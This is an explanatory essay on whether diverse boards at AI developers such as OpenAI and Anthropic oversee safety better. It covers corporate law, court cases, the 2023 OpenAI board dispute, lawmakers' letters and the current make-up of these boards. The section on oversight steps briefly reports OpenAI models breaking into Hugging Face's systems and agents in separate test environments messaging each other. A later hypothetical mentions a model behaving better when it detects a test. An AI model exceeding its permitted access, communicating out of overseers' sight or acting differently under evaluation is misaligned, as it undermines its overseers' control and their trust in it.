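# Diversity on AI company boards and the quality of safety oversight

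## What does a board do about safety, and what does it mean for a board to be diverse?

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for directing it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it supervises the managers who run the business from day to day. At companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a few people therefore have formal authority over whether to train, release or withdraw systems that could do serious harm. Critics have objected that these boards have too many men, too many white people or too many people from technology and finance, and some argue that more diverse boards would oversee safety better. That argument can be tested, but "oversee safety" and "diverse" each cover several different things, and evidence about one of them often doesn't apply to the others.

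### What a board can do that managers cannot

OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, as are many American companies, so this section starts with Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board directs a corporation's business unless its charter provides otherwise. Directors can act only as a group, so a single director can ask questions and argue but cannot give orders. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting, and three of them can carry a vote.

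The board's strongest power is over the chief executive, whom nobody lower in the company can remove. In 2026 a Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, upheld the decision of three directors of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, to dismiss its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas. Laster wrote that the directors had rationally concluded that Demoulas's "longstanding resistance to board oversight", among other conduct, threatened the company, according to *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court’s backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026). Demoulas's lawyers had expected a hard fight because of the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, even where the judges might have chosen differently.

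A board can also delegate much of its authority to a committee of a few directors, who then have time to focus on one subject. OpenAI (2024) announced such a committee for safety. At first, the committee only made recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. It is now the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation and can halt the release of a model, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

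The board also approves strategy, annual budgets, major spending and acquisitions. Some of the largest decisions also need shareholders' consent, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Directors need information to make these decisions, but their access to it is weaker than their legal powers suggest. In its current principles of corporate governance, adopted in June 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, observes that directors from outside management "do not typically have the same access to information as key managers". It recommends giving them direct access to people such as the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. Part-time directors could hardly work without this protection, but it means that a badly informed board can still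 be legally safe.

A company's legal form determines who chooses its directors and what goals they must pursue. In an ordinary corporation, such as Google's parent Alphabet, shareholders elect the directors, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, the directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, give Anthropic's purpose as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A company can also be controlled by a nonprofit or trust with a charitable or public purpose, which chooses some or all of the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic combine these forms. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose Long-Term Benefit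 Trust elects most of the board.

### Safety oversight in five steps

A board oversees safety by learning about the dangers of the company's products, questioning management about them and requiring changes. It may be good at one of these steps and poor at another. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, illustrates failures at the early steps, because a shareholder's lawsuit has made public much of what happened inside the company. In 2015 health agencies found listeria, a bacterium that can kill, in many of Blue Bell's products. The company recalled everything it had made and stopped production.

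Somebody has to notice a hazard and recognise it as one. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported that Blue Bell's head of operations testified in a February 2026 trial that the company had found possible listeria in its ice cream as early as 2011. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes a comparable lapse at OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw that AI agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages but did not grasp what this meant, and in July the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. If the documents become public, an outsider can judge this step by the time between the first warning inside the company and the board's first discussion of it.

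The warning then has to reach the board intact. The same Blue Bell witness said that the chief executive at the time, Paul Kruse, had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale. Kruse himself testified to regular reviews of inspection reports and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a board can meet every month and hear nothing about tests that nobody ran. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the shareholder had alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for overseeing food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2019 that those allegations were enough for the case to go forward. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) highlights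 the court's reasoning that following food regulations on paper did not imply that the directors had any system for monitoring safety themselves. The visible signs at this step are whether a safety committee exists, how often it meets, and whether reports can reach it without passing through the chief executive.

Once informed, directors have to challenge management by asking for missing information and rejecting inadequate answers. There is little record of this outside the minutes. A rare exception is the court testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held back a release on many other occasions. The dates of these requests and the dangers that prompted them are not public.

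Decisions are easier to see, because a company either recalls a product or leaves it on sale, and a developer either releases a model or holds it. Researchers can also measure how long a company takes to act once it knows about a defect. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure to compare makers of medical products.

Finally, staff on the factory floor or at the training cluster have to follow the board's decision, even under pressure from schedules and revenue. Boeing shows how hard this is. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing hundreds of people. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, reported that shareholders alleged the board had set up no safety oversight before the first crash and had ignored warnings before the second, and that a Delaware judge let most of the claim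 proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. By then, Boeing's board had created a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and managers had begun to present safety risks at every board meeting. Even so, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Repeated violations and incidents are the usual signs that safety decisions are not being followed, but nobody can count the accidents that the new committee may have prevented.

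All these signs can mislead. A company that tests harder finds more contamination, so a clean record may reflect either safety or neglect. A board that has never stopped a release may have had nothing dangerous to stop. Recall speed is among the better measures, because the defect already exists and the only question is how quickly the company acts. Court judgments are among the worse ones, because a board may oversee safety badly for years and never lose in court. In August 2026, judges dismissed the shareholders' claims over the 2024 Boeing blowout. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards, explains that directors are liable for failed oversight only if they acted in bad faith, knowing that they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. The Blue Bell case was the first of its kind to reach trial, after more than a decade of litigation, and the directors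 were still very likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

### Four things that "diverse" can mean

Demographic diversity is variety among directors in sex, race, ethnicity, nationality or age. Expertise diversity is variety in what they have learned from training and work, such as AI research, security, medicine, law or finance. Independence means that a director is not an employee and has no material business tie to the company. Variety of viewpoint means that directors disagree about something that matters, such as how dangerous the company's products are. People who call for diverse boards tend to conflate some of these, and so do official texts. The OECD advises boards to check that they have the right mix of "background and competences", and lists gender and age in the same sentence as accounting and digitalisation.

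A board can be diverse in demographics but not in expertise or viewpoint. Suppose an AI developer has seven directors, four of them women, born in six countries and aged between 36 and 74. All seven made their careers in banking or venture capital. Two are now executives of the developer, and a third runs a firm that sells it computing power. Before joining, all seven believed that the gravest danger to the company was falling behind its rivals. This board would be more demographically diverse than almost any other in the industry. But its expertise is nearly uniform, only four directors are independent, and nobody dissents on the question where dissent would be most useful. If the engineers report that a new model behaves better when it detects a test, no director has the expertise to judge how serious that is. A board of seven American men of about sixty, all without ties to the company,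 would have little demographic diversity, but its expertise would be much more varied if it included a machine-learning researcher, a virologist, a security engineer and a former aviation regulator.

Appointments seldom change all four at once. When the OpenAI Foundation put Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with government experience, on its board and safety committee, it gained technical knowledge but did not add a woman. At Blue Bell, two of the ten directors whom the shareholder sued were women, both in office since the 1990s, but most of the ten had close ties to management. Four belonged to the Kruse family, which had supplied three successive chief executives, and three more were or had been company managers. The shareholder also alleged social ties for the remaining three, and one of the two women had written a biography of a former chief executive. These details come from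 Slights (2018), in *Jack L. Marchand II v. John W. Barnhill, Jr*, the ruling that the Supreme Court reversed the following year. A single case cannot show that the women on that board made no difference, but counting them would not have revealed whether any director was independent enough of management to check it, which was largely what the lawsuit was about.

Researchers nonetheless mostly measure board diversity by counting directors in different groups. They most often count by sex, because it is easy to identify from a list of directors. Company records contain almost nothing about directors' viewpoints.

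### Better decisions and fairer ones

People who argue for diverse boards usually make two claims. One is that a diverse board decides better, meaning that it notices more, questions more, or acts sooner. The other is that it is fairer or more legitimate, whatever it decides. On the legitimacy view, there is something wrong with letting a few similar men control a technology that may change everybody's lives, even if their decisions are excellent.

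The OECD supports varied boards for the sake of better decisions. It wants a mix of directors "to avoid groupthink", the habit by which a close group stops testing its own assumptions. Its principles lean, if anything, against the argument that diversity makes a board more legitimate. Under them, a board should not act as "an assembly of individual representatives from various constituencies", because each director owes the same duty to the whole company. That passage concerns fairness between shareholders, and it fits less well when a company says it serves a wider public, as OpenAI does with its stated mission to benefit all of humanity. Under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice has spelled out that in OpenAI's case this means all of humanity. It is reasonable to object to one official, from a state of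 about a million people, representing everyone. Choosing different directors may not resolve that objection, since a woman on the board, for example, was not elected by women and has no mandate to speak for them.

Evidence about outcomes is relevant only to the claim about decisions. Even a flawless study of how women directors affect recalls, accidents or violations would not weaken the argument from legitimacy if it found no effect, or strengthen it if it found a large benefit.

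### How to read the statistics

Most of the relevant studies start from a correlation, meaning that two quantities tend to rise and fall together. It is usually measured by the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from -1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line pattern) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). The square of r is the share of variation that the two quantities have in common. If r between the proportion of women on boards and some safety score were 0.1, the two would share 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one per cent, of their variation, and knowing the proportion of women on one company's board would barely help to predict its safety score. An effect of that size might still prevent some injuries across thousands of companies.

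A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of one question into an average, normally giving more weight to the larger and more precise ones. This reduces error due to chance but not error that all the studies share, so the average can be very precise and still wrong.

The most worrying flaw is selection, because companies that appoint diverse boards may already differ from the rest in ways that explain their results. For example, Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that companies with women on the board announced their most serious recalls 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. The women may have caused the difference, or careful, well-run companies may both recruit women and recall quickly. To narrow this down, Wowak and colleagues looked at whether each company's recalls changed after its board gained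 women. This method accounts for whatever stays constant about a company, such as a long-standing culture of caution, but not for other changes that happen alongside the change in the board. A new chief executive might bring in women directors and tighten quality control in the same year, and recalls would then speed up even if the new directors had no part in it.

A natural experiment gives stronger evidence of causation. It is an outside event that changes some companies' boards for reasons unrelated to their performance, and the standard example is a law requiring a minimum share of women. Researchers can compare companies that had to change with companies that already complied or that the law did not cover. The comparison fails if something else, such as a financial crisis, affects the two groups differently in the same years, or if companies escape the law by changing their legal form.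 Even when it works, it measures the effect of directors whom companies had to appoint, perhaps in a hurry, and directors whom companies sought out voluntarily may have a different effect.

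## What pressure have lawmakers, investors and the public put on AI companies over their boards?

The best-documented public pressure over the make-up of an AI company's board concerned OpenAI, and it grew out of a dispute about another matter. In early November 2023, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI had six directors. Three worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in 2018, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

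On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman lost his seat and his role as chair. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within four days. The episode raised doubts about how much control a board's legal power over a chief executive gives it in practice, but much of the public argument that followed was about who the directors were.

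The settlement replaced most of the directors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. The board went from two women among six directors to none among three. The directors' votes on Altman explain the departures better than their sex does, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss him and also had to leave. But D'Angelo had voted the same way and kept his seat, so the vote does not explain everything. The board also lost expertise, because Sutskever was the company's chief scientist and Toner's job was research on technology and security.

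### The reaction to three white men

The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote on X, "Now let's add some women pls," according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI says Bret, Larry and Adam will work hard*. OpenAI had given Microsoft, its biggest investor, a non-voting observer on the board, and Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that there was now room for a technology giant but still not for a woman. The Australian publication Women's Agenda ran the headline *OpenAI’s refreshed board of Silicon Valley men needs women fast*. Ashley Mayer, who runs a venture capital firm, was glad for OpenAI's staff that Altman had returned, but found it dispiriting that three white men were now responsible for making AI benefit all of humanity.

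Adamczyk and Abrams (2023), in *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?*, collected Mayer's reaction and others. They also argued for a different board themselves, on the grounds that OpenAI's directors had unusual control over an unusually influential company and that people who build AI systems pass their biases on to those systems. Summers attracted particular criticism. Thorbecke, in *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives*, an analysis for CNN, recalled the uproar at Harvard almost twenty years earlier over remarks in which he had seemed to suggest that innate differences were holding women back in science and engineering, and for which he later apologised.

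Several leading women in AI told *Wired* that they would turn down a seat on OpenAI's board because they feared becoming tokens (MacLellan, 2023, *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board*). Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to track harms from AI, told CNN that a company can use a director without real power to deflect scrutiny. The women's reluctance also makes the demand for quick appointments harder to meet. A board that has just lost two women after a fight with the chief executive may have to show candidates that the next woman to oppose him would be less likely to lose her seat.

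Board advisers interviewed by Fortune magazine said that OpenAI's interim board lacked expertise and was too small, as well as lacking diversity in sex and race (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*). Greg Lau of RSR Partners thought that Summers and Taylor would bring order but that the board needed people who understood AI and the debate over where it was heading. Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more experience of governing complicated organisations, and directors from other parts of the world. She also warned that so few directors could easily fall into groupthink. Yet she wanted the new board to present a united front and declare its "unequivocal support" for Altman, which might have calmed the staff but is hard to reconcile with the hope that more varied directors would challenge him.

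When Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might add women to its board, Elon Musk replied that what mattered was having directors who "deeply understand AI and will stand up to Sam". He was asking for expertise and independence, which directors of either sex can lack. Musk and Sam Altman had been the only two members of OpenAI's first board in 2015, according to Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*, and by 2023 Musk had founded a rival AI company. Phil Siegel, the founder of a nonprofit that runs simulations of threats, also left demographics aside. In Fox News' *Congress AI concerns would make Orwell blush, after Sam Altmans testimony*, he hoped that investors would demand a larger and more professional board, with perhaps one founder, one or two activists and several experienced directors, and he doubted that regulation could produce one.

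Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had just chosen four new directors for its own nonprofit parent. They included Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Edwin Macharia, who founded a consulting firm focused on Africa and the Middle East. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told MacLellan that OpenAI's board represented "the tiniest possible slice of humanity". Comparing the two boards was a little unfair, because Mozilla had spent six months on its search and OpenAI had put its interim board together in days to end a crisis.

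OpenAI never defended the all-male board as permanent. In messages that OpenAI published when Altman formally returned, Altman said that the three directors would build "a board of diverse perspectives", and Taylor promised a "qualified, diverse Board" with experience ranging from technology to safety and policy. Taylor repeated the pledge on X on the evening of 29 November, California time, adding that he intended to step away once the transitional work was done, and he made it again on 8 December. All of these promises came before any lawmaker is known to have written to the company about diversity, so they do not appear to have been a response to letters from Congress.

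### The letter from Cleaver and Lee

Congressional interest first focused on Altman's dismissal. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said on 27 November that OpenAI's board should tell the public what its safety concerns had been, and considered a letter or a hearing, according to The Daily Wire's *Silicon Valley Rep Calls For OpenAI Transparency*. Two other Democrats, Emanuel Cleaver of Missouri and Barbara Lee of California, then wrote to OpenAI about its directors, and Lee publicised the letter on 14 December. News outlets often described it as a letter from the Congressional Black Caucus, the group of Black members of Congress. Cleaver and Lee co-chaired the caucus's technology initiative, which aimed to increase African American inclusion at every level of the industry, according to Rep. Emanuel Cleaver's office's *CBC TECH2025 Co-Chairs Cleaver and Lee Lead Congressional Black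 Caucus Members* (2023).

Cleaver and Lee wrote that AI was advancing fast and could bring serious misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. Because the consequences would reach all of humanity, they argued, people with "the full spectrum of human experience" should guide its development. They noted that OpenAI had a nonprofit board and a mission to benefit everyone, but that the board now consisted entirely of white men. In a passage quoted in The Hub News' *OpenAI Responds to Congressional Black Caucus Letter*, they added that OpenAI's next appointments would show whether it was sincere about its commitments to diversity, equity and inclusion.

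The lawmakers also wrote that the industry's lack of diversity was "deeply intertwined with the problems of bias and discrimination in AI systems", and that OpenAI could fully address those problems only with more women and people of colour in its upper ranks. They urged OpenAI to move quickly and to include "subject matter expertise with perspective from the African American community", according to People of Color in Tech's *OpenAI Responds To Congressional Black Caucus’ Call For Board Diversity* (2024).

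The argument is stronger on legitimacy than on safety. If a company says it acts for all of humanity, outsiders can fairly ask why its board is drawn from such a small part of it. People who have suffered discrimination might also be quicker to recognise bias, which is one kind of harm. But the letter opened with misuse and accidents, and the argument about bias does not carry over to those, because a director who understands discrimination well may still be unable to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

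Cleaver and Lee sent the company five questions and asked for answers by 29 December. They could not force a reply, because Republicans controlled the House and so neither of them chaired a committee that could issue a subpoena. But they could embarrass the company at a time when it wanted a say in how Congress would regulate AI.

OpenAI's reply, signed by Altman and Taylor, was dated 5 January 2024, a week after the deadline, according to Republic World's *OpenAI answers CBC concerns on lack of diversity in board* (2024). Altman and Taylor called a complete and diverse board one of the company's top priorities. They agreed that including women and people of colour was important to the future of AI, and said the company remained committed to addressing harmful biases. As their main practical detail, they said OpenAI was working with an executive search firm. They did not directly answer the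 request for a Black perspective on the board.

Cleaver welcomed the use of an outside firm but was disappointed by the reply. He told TechCrunch he had hoped OpenAI would say, or at least imply, that it was actively looking across ethnic, racial and gender lines. His disappointment seems justified, because apart from the search firm, the reply added little to what Altman and Taylor had already promised in public. In a separate letter on corporate accountability, his colleagues in the Congressional Black Caucus asked other companies to reaffirm their diversity commitments and to report on what had become of their 2020 pledges on racial and economic inequality.

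### Did the letter change the board?

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors, all women. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had led the Gates Foundation and had earlier helped develop cancer drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech. Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony. Fidji Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart and had previously run Facebook's app. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, bringing it to seven members, three of them women.

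The letter from Cleaver and Lee may have influenced OpenAI's choice of directors, but OpenAI might have made the same appointments at the same time without it. OpenAI, which had promised diversity in general terms, appointed three directors, all women, about twelve weeks after the letter and nine weeks after replying to it. But it had promised a diverse board before Cleaver and Lee wrote, and journalists, researchers and professional advisers were also asking for one. Newspapers had been naming women as possible directors since November, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer.

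Many people wanted women on the board, so the letter's own influence is easier to look for in a request more particular to Cleaver and Lee, for expertise with an African American perspective. Nothing in the March announcement responds to that request. The company said it chose the new directors for their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complicated regulation, and mentioned neither the letter nor diversity. The omission proves little, since companies rarely credit their critics and few directors would want to be told they were chosen for their sex. The criticism as a whole probably had some effect, and the letter probably added a modest amount to it. The search firm's instructions and early lists of candidates would settle the matter if they showed whether OpenAI changed its search after 14 December.

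The appointments also addressed some of the professional advisers' complaints better than others. Seligman brought the legal knowledge that Lenkov had asked for, and the board had more than doubled in size. None of the three new directors specialized in AI research or cybersecurity. Simo came from outside OpenAI but later joined its management as chief executive of applications, which ended her independence from the company.

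### Later demands, and the stock market

Much of the later pressure on AI companies has been about control, candour and conflicts of interest. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general about OpenAI's nonprofit status, arguing that Altman's dismissal had turned into a fight between the nonprofit and the profit-making side, which the profit-making side had won. In 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about safety and the treatment of whistleblowers. They also pointed out that three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were no longer on the board. They were concerned about directors losing their seats after opposing the chief executive, which could happen to a director of any background.

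In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The request concerned the independence of the people in charge, which is a matter of board composition but not of demographics. That summer Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in demanding information about security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) said both companies had replied but neither had disclosed enough.

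Calls for more women on boards continued. In October 2025 the office of Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the wife of California's governor, published a study of 140 of the best-funded private AI companies headquartered in the state. Women held 15 per cent of the board seats, and more than 40 per cent of the boards had no women (Hinchliffe, 2025, *More than 40% of AI startups in California have zero women*). All-male boards were more common at companies that had raised between $50 million and $99 million (62 per cent) than at those that had raised more than $100 million (32 per cent).

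Hinchliffe takes this to mean that boards improve as companies grow, perhaps because larger companies start to seek commercial and operational experience. But the figures compare different companies at one point in time, so they would look the same if investors had put more money into companies that already had women on their boards. Hinchliffe's explanation for the low numbers is more convincing. Founders and investors hold most of the seats on a private company's board, women are scarce in both groups, and boards tend to fill the remaining seats with people they know. A lawmaker's letter can do little about that, because investors get their seats when they invest.

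Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. In June, an academic writing for the broadcaster CNA had observed that listing would expose the AI businesses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX to the scrutiny of public markets for the first time (*As SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic plan blockbuster IPOs*, 2026). Commentators on Anthropic's filing then focused on power. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release could still do so after the company missed a revenue target. Stokel-Walker likewise asked who could actually say no.

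The new shareholders could do little about the directors. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board, and the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so they could defeat a resolution calling for a more diverse board even if every other shareholder backed it. Public demands for a different mix of directors at AI companies seem sparse after March 2024, but this is uncertain. Large investors often raise such matters in private meetings, which leave no public record.

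### What a listing used to require

Listing would have had more effect on board diversity a few years earlier, when companies faced several requirements that were no longer in force by the time Anthropic listed. If an AI developer based in San Francisco with seven directors had joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2022, a 2018 California law, SB 826, would have required it to have at least three women on its board. A second California law, AB 979, passed in 2020, would have required two directors from under-represented racial or ethnic groups or from sexual minorities by the end of 2022. Nasdaq's own rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 2021, would have required the company, after a transition period, to have two diverse directors, normally including one woman, or to explain publicly why it did not. Goldman Sachs, one of the largest arrangers of listings, also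 refused at the time to take companies public in the United States or western Europe without two diverse directors.

None of these pressures would have applied to OpenAI in 2023, because the company had no listed shares. Even at their height, they did not apply to the private companies that were developing much of the most advanced AI.

Judges struck down the California laws first. In April 2022 Terry Green, a judge in Los Angeles, ruled against AB 979, and in May, after a trial, Maureen Duffy-Lewis ruled against SB 826, the women's quota. Both relied on the equal protection guarantee in California's constitution, which requires a state that sorts people by race or sex to show that it has a compelling reason and that no milder measure would do. The state's lawyers argued that the women's quota was a remedy for discrimination, but Duffy-Lewis found that they had not proved specific, unlawful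 discrimination in the choice of directors, and that the legislature's real aim was balance between the sexes for its own sake. In 2023 a federal judge also ruled against AB 979.

Some people object to quotas on principle because a quota makes a candidate's sex or race decisive, which is unfair to the person who loses the seat. Supporters reply that sex was already decisive in practice. If directors recruit people they know, and those people are mostly men, they can exclude women for decades without intending to discriminate. Supporters also point out that SB 826 let companies add seats, so no sitting director had to leave. That answers only part of the objection, since a man could still be denied a new seat because of his sex. The point about recruitment is more persuasive as an explanation of all-male boards than as a legal defence of quotas, because the judges wanted proof of unlawful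 acts, which informal recruitment seldom provides.

Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, had argued in 2018 that California could not dictate the boards of most large companies based there, because they are incorporated in Delaware. Under a long-standing doctrine of American law, the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, including the election of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, so a revived California law would face the same objection.

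Nasdaq's rule was milder than a quota, because a company could comply by stating that it disagreed with the goal, and the exchange did not judge the explanation. The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment, a group founded by the campaigner Edward Blum, still argued in court that the rule pushed companies to choose directors by race and sex. In December 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the rule by nine votes to eight. The majority held that the SEC could approve an exchange's rules only if they served the purposes of the 1934 law on securities trading, such as preventing fraud and manipulation, and that disclosing directors' race, sex and sexuality did not. It did not decide whether the rule was discriminatory. The dissenting judges argued that Nasdaq was a private body responding to what investors wanted to know, and that Congress had given the SEC only a limited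 role in reviewing such choices.

These rulings do not make a letter like Cleaver and Lee's unlawful, because OpenAI was free to ignore it. People who object to any preference by race or sex will still think it improper for members of Congress to urge one on a company they may later regulate. The lawmakers' best answer is that they also asked for subject expertise, and that widening a search is different from reserving a seat. That difference is real, but it matters less if everyone involved understands which candidates the search is supposed to produce.

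### The retreat of investors, and the European exception

Investors had put more constant pressure on most listed companies than legislators had. Many large funds take voting advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend votes for or against directors at companies' annual meetings. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services, used to recommend voting against the director responsible for nominations if a board had no women or, at larger companies, no members of racial or ethnic minorities. In February 2025 it stopped considering these factors at American companies. Its main rival, Glass Lewis, kept its own diversity policy for the time being but began to flag recommendations based on it so that clients could vote differently. Goldman Sachs dropped its board diversity requirement for companies it takes public the same month, citing legal developments, and the fund managers BlackRock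 and Vanguard removed numerical diversity targets from their American voting guidelines.

By then the federal government had begun to push companies in the opposite direction. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify large companies and foundations for possible investigation over diversity programmes that the administration considered illegal. Boards could now worry that trying to appoint more women would attract the government's attention, whereas previously they had risked protest votes for having too few.

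A 2022 European Union directive on gender balance gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill at least 40 per cent of non-executive seats or 33 per cent of all directors' seats with members of the less represented sex, depending on which target their country chose. Companies that fall short must compare candidates by clear criteria set in advance. If two candidates are equally qualified, the company must normally prefer the one from the less represented sex. Rejected candidates can ask for the reasons.

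This procedure reflects two earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 1995 the court rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men, and in 1997 it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on a man's individual circumstances. European defenders of the directive can therefore say that no company has to appoint the weaker candidate. Critics can answer that directors' qualifications are so hard to rank that companies have wide discretion in deciding who is "equally qualified". The directive covers only companies with a registered office in the EU and shares on a regulated market there, so it does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. It also deals only with sex, and would not have advanced Cleaver and Lee's request.

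After a long rise, women's share of board seats in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly all sizeable listed American companies, has levelled off at around 30 per cent. Women's share of new appointments has dropped from its peak in the early 2020s, but boards replace only a few members each year, so the drop takes time to show in the total. For example, if women held 30 per cent of seats, a tenth of all seats changed hands in a year, and women left in proportion to their numbers but made up only 23 per cent of the newcomers, their overall share would fall by 0.1 × (30 − 23) = 0.7 percentage points. Weaker pressure is probably one reason boards now appoint fewer women. But the Nasdaq ruling, the president's order and the proxy advisers' retreat came within about three months of one another, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which of them mattered, or how much boards would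 have changed without any of them.

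## Who sits on the boards of the leading AI developers now?

OpenAI's board has grown from seven directors to 11 since three women joined in March 2024, and all the current directors who joined after them are men. In September 2026, two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors were women. In early October, Anthropic's board had six directors, two of them women, and one empty seat. Two weeks later, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of that board, had four trustees, all men.

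| Body | Date (2026) | Members | Women | From outside management | AI research or safety background | Role in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | September | 11 | 2 (18%) | 10 | 2 | Has a Safety and Security Committee |
| OpenAI Group board | September | 9 with a vote | 2 (22%) | 8 | 0 | The Foundation's committee covers the company |
| Anthropic board | 7 October | 6, one seat empty | 2 (33%) | 4 | 1, the chief executive | The trust advises the company's leaders |
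| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 21 October | 4, one seat empty | 0 | 4 | 0 | Advises on decisions about AI's risks |

OpenAI has two rows because the nonprofit Foundation and the company it controls have separate boards with mostly the same members. Its figures combine the eight directors listed in June in OpenAI's *Our structure* with three later appointments. The names of Anthropic's directors come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that works through the company's certificate of incorporation. The trustees' names come from *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The table leaves out Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, so it does not describe the industry as a whole.

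A director can come from outside management without being independent. OpenAI describes everyone on its June board except Sam Altman as independent. That includes the chair, Bret Taylor, who runs another AI company, Sierra, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). At Anthropic, Yasmin Razavi is not an employee, but she holds the seat that belongs to preferred shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, also describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors but exempts controlled companies.

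The table omits race and ethnicity because OpenAI's announcements of its three newest directors mention neither, and guessing from names and photographs would be unreliable. The OpenAI Foundation does describe David Vélez, who joined in July 2026, as Colombian, and Inside Philanthropy reports that Adebayo Ogunlesi was born in Lagos. The board is therefore somewhat more international than it was in 2023, when the recruiter Patricia Lenkov criticised it for lacking directors from other parts of the world.

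### OpenAI adds security, finance and AI safety

Paul Nakasone, a retired American general who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who founded the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, joined in January 2025. By June 2026, Larry Summers and Fidji Simo had left the board, and Simo had moved into OpenAI's management.

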